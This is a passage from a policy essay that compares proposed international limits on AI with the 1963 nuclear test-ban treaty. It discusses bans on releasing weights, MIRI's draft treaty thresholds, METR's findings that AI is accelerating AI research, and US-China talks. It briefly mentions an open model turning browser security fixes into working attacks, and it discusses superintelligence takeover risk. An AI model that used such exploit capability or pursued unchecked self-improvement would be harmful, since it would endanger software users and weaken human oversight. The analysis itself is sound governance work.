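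A ban on releasing weights would also cause losses outside China. Amazon and Meta have released weights, and OpenAI has released a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists new open models from Arcee AI, an American start-up, and Cohere, a Canadian company. The French company Mistral also releases weights. A ban would divide American industry, because it would protect companies that sell access to closed models and hurt those that publish models or build products on free ones. Countries without a strong developer might lose the most, because open models let them use advanced AI without a foreign company's permission and they have no substitute.

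Releasing weights does carry its own danger. A company that sells access can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Closed models generally reach a given level of ability first, so the ability would still exist under a ban on releasing weights, but it would stay with companies that can supervise its use. Once weights are released, no one can control the risk, and in that respect they resemble fallout more than large training runs do.

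That makes motives hard to judge. A government could support a ban out of concern about cyberattacks while knowing that the ban would also remove its own companies' cheapest competitors. American officials had similarly mixed motives in 1963.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence and responsibility in the military use of AI (Cleobury 2024, *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*).

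Agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions may not have required the United States or China to give anything up. The United States had already adopted human control as its own policy in 2022, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a computer decide on a launch. A leader has strong reasons not to hand over that decision, whatever other countries do. Both countries already have a system of human command to use instead of automated launch.

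The statement did not restrict most military uses of AI. A computer can still analyse warning signals, suggest targets or rank options for a president who has a few minutes to choose. If its analysis is wrong, a human could make a disastrous decision while still formally in control. The statement was also a political declaration, with no inspections or penalties.

Unlike the 1963 treaty, it did not obviously favour the side that was ahead. Downs and colleagues would call it shallow, but it could still be useful. Automated launch would be extremely dangerous, and a government later tempted by it, perhaps because new missiles had shortened the time for a decision, would have to break a public commitment.

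### A treaty that blocks the substitutes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cost the leaders far more. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training everywhere. The draft sets these limits:

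| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Sixteen of the chips that were standard in AI data centres in 2025 cost about $500,000 together and could perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week. They would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. That limit is therefore well beyond the reach of hobbyists and small laboratories, but leading developers had already exceeded it. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took five times as much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by the middle of 2025. The coalition could make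 exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The separate limit on further training covers the route Moonshot took. Without it, developers could keep improving any powerful existing model. Scher and colleagues recognise that people will go on using open models they have already downloaded, but think governments could stop anyone from making large changes to them. If a developer split the work into smaller runs, each run above 10^22 would still need the inspectors' approval.

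The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, on the reasoning that capability depends on both computation and algorithms, so "limiting only one of these factors" would let AI improve through the other. If the threefold yearly trend continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, until even ordinary home computers became a problem. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research and want to keep the ban as narrow as possible. They think it would be easier to enforce because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work.

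Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Losing that lead would be a much larger sacrifice than giving up a method the country no longer needed. But the United States might keep its lead even if the limits burdened it heavily, because the draft treaty lets countries go on using existing models. Whichever country had the best models when the treaty took effect would keep them, and nobody else could legally train a much better one. Bethe's group expected a complete halt to nuclear tests to favour the leader for the same reason.

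To show that states can agree on a numerical limit, MIRI's draft cites the superpowers' 150-kiloton ceiling on underground tests, which required the Americans to give up little. The draft's precedents for going below existing levels are better precedents for a painful limit. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1991 treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by thousands. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as partly a bargain that let the nuclear states keep their weapons while others got access to nuclear power.

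### A ban on AI that improves AI

Other proposals are narrower and would limit the use of AI to build better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each new model helps create the next. In November 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar said that banning recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. His proposal concerns American law, but a treaty could contain the same rule.

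The best evidence of what the leading states would lose under such a ban comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of research at Anthropic by a small METR team. The team examined internal test results, computing and staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

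A rough calculation shows what that means. Call the earlier pace 1 and the present pace 2. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without it the pace would be

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

A ban would therefore slow Anthropic's progress by about 40 per cent, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. METR's estimates of the present pace run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the tests. With the same 80 per cent share, the ban would slow progress by 7 per cent at the bottom of that range and 52 per cent at the top. When METR included models from other companies, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times.

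Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the removed passages contained confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, Anthropic knows something about using AI for research that its competitors do not, and a ban would take more from the leader than from the companies behind it. Critics of the 1963 treaty said that it took less from the leaders than from the countries behind them.

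The cost may also be growing. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and can plausibly credit AI for the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably crossed it. On 10 November the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

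How much the ban would hold back the leading states would depend on what it covered. Almost every AI company now uses models to write code, and a rule against all such help would change how its researchers work. A rule against research that AI does entirely by itself would disrupt their work much less at present, because models still need people for some of the most important decisions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models are quickly getting better at the kinds of task that matter for AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

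The leaders could therefore accept a narrow ban today without giving up much, because they cannot yet do well what it would prohibit. In 1963, by contrast, the superpowers gave up a method they had used heavily and learned a great deal from. The ban would also limit the method many researchers fear most, since AI that improves itself without human direction could become dangerous faster than anyone could respond. The leaders might have to give up more later. If models learn to choose good research projects, a company that expects to build self-improving AI first will have much more to lose. Daley similarly argues that a state has little reason to help its rivals monitor its work if it believes a large lead would give it a lasting advantage.

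MIRI's draft may already need changing for this reason. It controls training and research but lets people run existing models, because checking what every model is doing would require much more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a treaty would also have to control inference once AI could substantially automate its own development. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, that point is close or has already passed, and an effective treaty would have to restrict how the leading companies use models they have already built.

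## Whether states behind in AI would accept such a limit

Controls that strict have few supporters in Washington or Beijing, but in September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies asked for something milder. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Beijing's reaction is the best indication so far of how a state that is behind would respond to a limit proposed by those ahead.

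### The charge of monopoly

Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His proposals would have slowed American companies while they were ahead and denied China some of its means of catching up.

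Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded within two days that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Analysts in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, were blunter. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

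These analysts do not speak for the government, but their complaint closely resembles Beijing's in 1963. The foreign ministry had already used similar language in June 2026, when it said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", as translated in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) reports that the ministry also called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development.

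China has not rejected every kind of limit. A day after his remark about fear-mongering, Guo said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control. He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Some Chinese experts object specifically to slowing development. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese state on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He thought rules should make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold back the technology, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). A rule about how people may use AI therefore looks easier for Beijing to accept than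 a cap on how powerful AI can become.

American politicians also cite the rivalry with China as a reason not to stop. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too.

By November, the United States and China had almost swapped their positions of 1963, when Washington backed the test ban and Beijing rejected it. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump opposed global rules on AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump was therefore not trying to lock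 in an American lead by treaty, though he may have been trying to keep it by other means. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### Staying out and catching up

The superpowers could tolerate French and Chinese tests after 1963 because a few more bombs in Paris or Beijing would not overtake thousands in Washington and Moscow. A state that stayed out of an AI limit might overtake the states that observed it. Suppose the outsider goes on improving its models at the pace the leader kept before the limit. Then

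months until the outsider draws level = lead in months ÷ (1 − leader's pace ÷ outsider's pace)

Finke assumes a seven-month American lead. If American progress stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months. If a ban on using AI to improve AI slowed American progress by 40 per cent, the rough estimate for Anthropic, catching up would take 17.5 months.

The United States could therefore hardly accept a limit that held it back unless China joined, although it accepted the 1963 treaty without China. China's refusal could now stop the United States from signing, which gives China bargaining power it lacked in 1963. The United States might respond by offering better terms, or it might decide not to negotiate at all.

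Most other countries are in a much weaker position than China. The chips they need to train a leading model mostly come from one supply chain. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty treats this chain as the main place to enforce a limit. A government in the 1960s could look for its own uranium and build its own reactor, but a government today can't easily reproduce the chip supply chain. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most nations.

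China is trying to build its own chip supply chain. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, one tier below the best. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's restrictions, and the best Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than years. Still, a shortage of chips would make it harder for China to use an American pause to move ahead.

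India would probably lose little at first from a cap on the largest training runs. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) points out that India is not yet advancing the most powerful models, so its government worries more about getting people to use AI and handling the consequences. But the cap may constrain India later, and in 1996 India objected to a test ban that left the leading nuclear states with better substitutes for testing.

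### Danger without fallout

Fallout crossed borders, which gave people in countries without nuclear weapons a reason to support the 1963 treaty. They did not need to understand bomb design to object to strontium-90 in their children's food.

Training an AI model leaves nothing comparable. Some harm from AI is visible, but people cannot usually trace it to the training run that made it possible. In late November 2026 someone attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. A voter who hears of such an attack may want better computer security or tougher punishment for hackers, neither of which requires a treaty. A government may blame its rival's models and build stronger ones for defence. Bessent argued in November that an American lead was the best protection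 against "dangerous" Chinese models.

This makes it harder to predict whether the public would force governments to act. MIRI thinks an alarming crisis or a near miss could prompt governments to act. But experts might argue for months about whether AI caused a disaster, whereas it was clear that a bomb had made the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* ill.

The most feared danger also differs from fallout in a way that could make agreement easier. Each state that stopped atmospheric tests made the air a little cleaner, whatever the others did. In the worked example, that allowed a state behind to stay out and still receive 2.5 of the ban's 3 units of benefit. MIRI argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country. If that is right, and the state behind is itself able to build one, then other countries' restraint does not protect it from its own programme. Its choice in the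 worked example changes:

| State behind | Joins | Stays out, if others' restraint still helps it | Stays out, if one developer can cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | −2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| With help | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

Without help, a state that is behind in AI still stays out, but the same help that was far too small in the fallout case would now be enough to bring it in. This holds only if its government believes in the danger. A government that thinks like Gao will see large benefits in continuing and little to fear, so it will refuse to sign, as France did in 1963. A persuasive demonstration of the risk might therefore win more signatures than a generous offer of help.

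### Guessing what is outgrown

The negotiators in Moscow knew a good deal about both the testing method they were banning and the one they left legal. American testers had first contained an underground explosion almost six years earlier. Leading AI developers have no comparable period to find out whether a substitute for large training runs works. Moonshot's further training of Kimi took only about three months. A government that gave up large training runs because further training seemed good enough might learn a year later that the gains had run out.

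This uncertainty makes an agreement harder to reach, because officials will hesitate to give up something they may need. But the leaders will also find it harder to write a rule that favours them. If neither Washington nor Beijing can tell which methods will matter in two years, each has less reason to suspect that the other designed the text to its own advantage. A treaty that expires or comes up for renewal after a short period would reduce the risk for both.

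A lead in AI might also last longer than a lead in nuclear weapons. France and China did not need to match the American arsenal, because a small force that could destroy a few cities was enough to deter an attack. Nobody knows whether a country could similarly feel safe with a certain level of AI even if others had more. If the leader's models keep speeding up its research, the gap might widen after any agreement that leaves that research legal.

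States that are behind in AI should then welcome limits on the leader, and the leader should resist them. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. He doubts that a race towards a lasting monopoly would give states a similar reason for restraint.

### A first step or false comfort

People who think a modest AI limit is worth having can point to the 1963 treaty, whose main rule France and China eventually followed without joining. A first AI limit that governments could accept without giving up much might likewise create a norm that outlasts their reasons for accepting it.

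Even MIRI, which wants much stricter controls, expects governments to begin with modest steps. It suggests that the United States and China first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and research at home, and share limited information. Next, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and disclose what their most powerful systems can do. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that, and other countries would join later.

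The objection is that a limit that requires little sacrifice can take the pressure off governments while the dangerous work goes on. After 1963 the superpowers kept developing new warheads through underground tests for almost three decades, and people no longer had fresh fallout in their food to remind them of it. The treaty did at least remove a real harm, which a cap on pre-training would not do if developers reached the same abilities by further training. Ministers might tell voters that they had dealt with the risk, and then find it harder to ask for a second treaty.

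Which of these happens probably depends on whether the first agreement creates inspectors or records that a stricter one could use. The 1963 treaty created neither. An AI agreement that required countries to count their chips and report large training runs would barely restrict anyone, but it would give later negotiators most of the information they need. A promise to stay below a very high training limit, with no counting or reporting, would give them almost none.

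How easily the parties can change the rule also matters. MIRI's draft would set up a technical body that could revise the training thresholds as methods improve. Its head could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days, and the parties would review the whole agreement every three years. But the United States and China could each veto any lasting change, so a leader in AI that had moved on to a new method could block lasting restrictions on that method.

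### What the leaders could offer

A country that leads in AI can let another country use a powerful model without handing over the model's weights or the knowledge needed to build one. The second country could benefit from AI in medicine or software while the number of states able to create dangerous systems stayed small. Kennedy had no such option when he offered to help France. George Ball objected that helping France would create another nuclear power, but his objection does not apply to giving a country access to a model.

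De Gaulle's objection does apply, because the supplier can cut off access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned only on 1 July, according to the legal publication *Lawfare*. The Indian government said that month that Washington had promised India continued access to American AI, but India's need for such a promise shows that it knows Washington could break it. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) links the promise to the expansion of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that wants to strengthen AI supply chains.

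China gives poorer countries an alternative. According to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, and 29 countries are taking part, though India stayed out. Chinese companies also publish the weights of strong models, and nobody can switch off a model from abroad once a user has downloaded it. Countries that can get those models for free will want more from Washington before they accept a limit, especially a ban on releasing weights.

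China itself would want chips. The United States has been moving away from supplying them, and a chip that China bought for permitted work could also train a prohibited model. MIRI's draft would reduce that risk by requiring members to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. A member would also have to give a year's notice before leaving, and the coalition could use that year to make sure the member did not keep the means to build superintelligence. These protections would make it safer to sell chips to a rival. But the buyer would have to accept foreign monitors and a condition on leaving, which is close to what de Gaulle refused.

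Some help would be easier to give because it does not make anyone's models stronger. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A country without its own testers could use that expertise to learn what the models it buys can do. Help could also go to the skilled people whom a ban on some AI research would put out of work. MIRI's draft cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work after the Cold War.

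### How MIRI's draft treats states that stay out

The 1963 treaty imposed nothing on states that did not join. American officials discussed blockades and air attacks against the Chinese programme, but only in secret and outside the treaty. MIRI's proposed AI agreement, by contrast, includes the possibility of force in its text.

Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. They must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce this ban on outsiders, though they need not take such measures themselves. The technical body would track sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines and would have to approve them, which could leave an outsider without the hardware for large training runs.

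Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a state or another group is trying to build superintelligence. Members could restrict its trade, freeze assets, deny visas or take the matter to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could use narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military force against the facilities involved. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous activity ended. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would review whether the force had been necessary and proportionate.

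MIRI defends the threat to attack data centres by arguing that frightened governments might attack a rival's data centres anyway, and that agreed procedures would give them other options to try first. The threat also avoids the weakness in the 1963 treaty that let France and China continue testing. But it would be least credible against nuclear-armed states such as India, Russia and France, which are the most able to ignore it, because bombing a data centre in one of them could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

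Other countries would also have more reason to complain than they had in 1963, because the United States and China would decide everything important between themselves. If France were asked to let them approve work at Mistral, its government would have more reason than de Gaulle had to object to decisions made without France. MIRI leaves open whether the council would ever admit other members.

### Why better monitoring may not help

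Daley draws a different lesson from the test-ban talks than the critics who think the leaders kept the testing method they wanted. He points out that neither the Soviet offer of three inspections nor the American demand for seven came from technical experts. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

To see how similar disputes might arise over AI, he imagines an agreement between the United States and China that requires each to declare any training run above a certain size. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that were hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if something did not match. Both countries could keep developing AI, and the agreement would only give each of them warning of what the other was doing.

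The same records would help a spy. A data centre that trains commercial models may also work for an intelligence agency or the armed forces. Someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can bring its chips together, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. Daley contrasts nuclear missile silos, which are large and hard to mistake for anything else, with a fermenter, which might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

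Improved analysis increases the risk that monitoring will be used for spying, because it can draw more conclusions from the same data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and study them later with better AI. A government that fears this will share less data. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the rival country will use that doubt to demand tighter inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can leave less room for agreement.

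The nuclear record only partly supports him, since the United States asked for fewer inspections as seismology improved. But better seismology let the Americans learn more from outside the Soviet Union. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but can't show what it is computing, so better AI monitoring will usually mean more access inside data centres.

States that are behind may have the most to lose from giving inspectors access. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, and Chinese officials might not want Americans to know exactly how many advanced chips they have. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that former US officials support renewed talks on AI safety partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

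Daley's proposed remedy is monitoring equipment that lets the inspected country check what information leaves its data centre. He wants both sides to test such equipment together before negotiating, because governments will defend technical positions more stubbornly once a treaty depends on them. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparations for the comprehensive test ban. AI negotiators would need to move much faster, and Daley admits nobody has shown the equipment would work against a determined state.

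### The talks in late 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The White House statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the otherwise similar Chinese statement uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

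The original hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from June 1963, weeks before the test-ban treaty, so such a channel can come shortly before a real limit, though it can also exist for years without one. A line for reporting incidents requires neither side to give up anything, and each can decide what counts as an incident.

After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. This goes further than the promise Biden and Xi made on nuclear weapons in 2024, but it is unclear how much further, because Bessent described the scope in two ways in the same sentence. He said humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Letting a computer choose targets for a single drone would violate the first description but might be allowed under the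 second.

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Burnham began presenting it as an honest broker for a global agreement in September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and on 30 November Burnham proposed that its members agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

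- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these aims would ban a method of building AI. Burnham warned that systems able to improve themselves without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point", but the compact as announced does not prohibit developing them. It would mainly burden the companies with the most advanced models, which would have to reveal more about their work. Countries without such companies would give up very little and would receive warnings and test results they cannot now produce. They have much less reason to call the compact a monopoly than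 China and France had to call the test ban one in 1963.

Persuading the leaders is harder. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi were to meet again. Burnham announced the compact eleven days after Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules.
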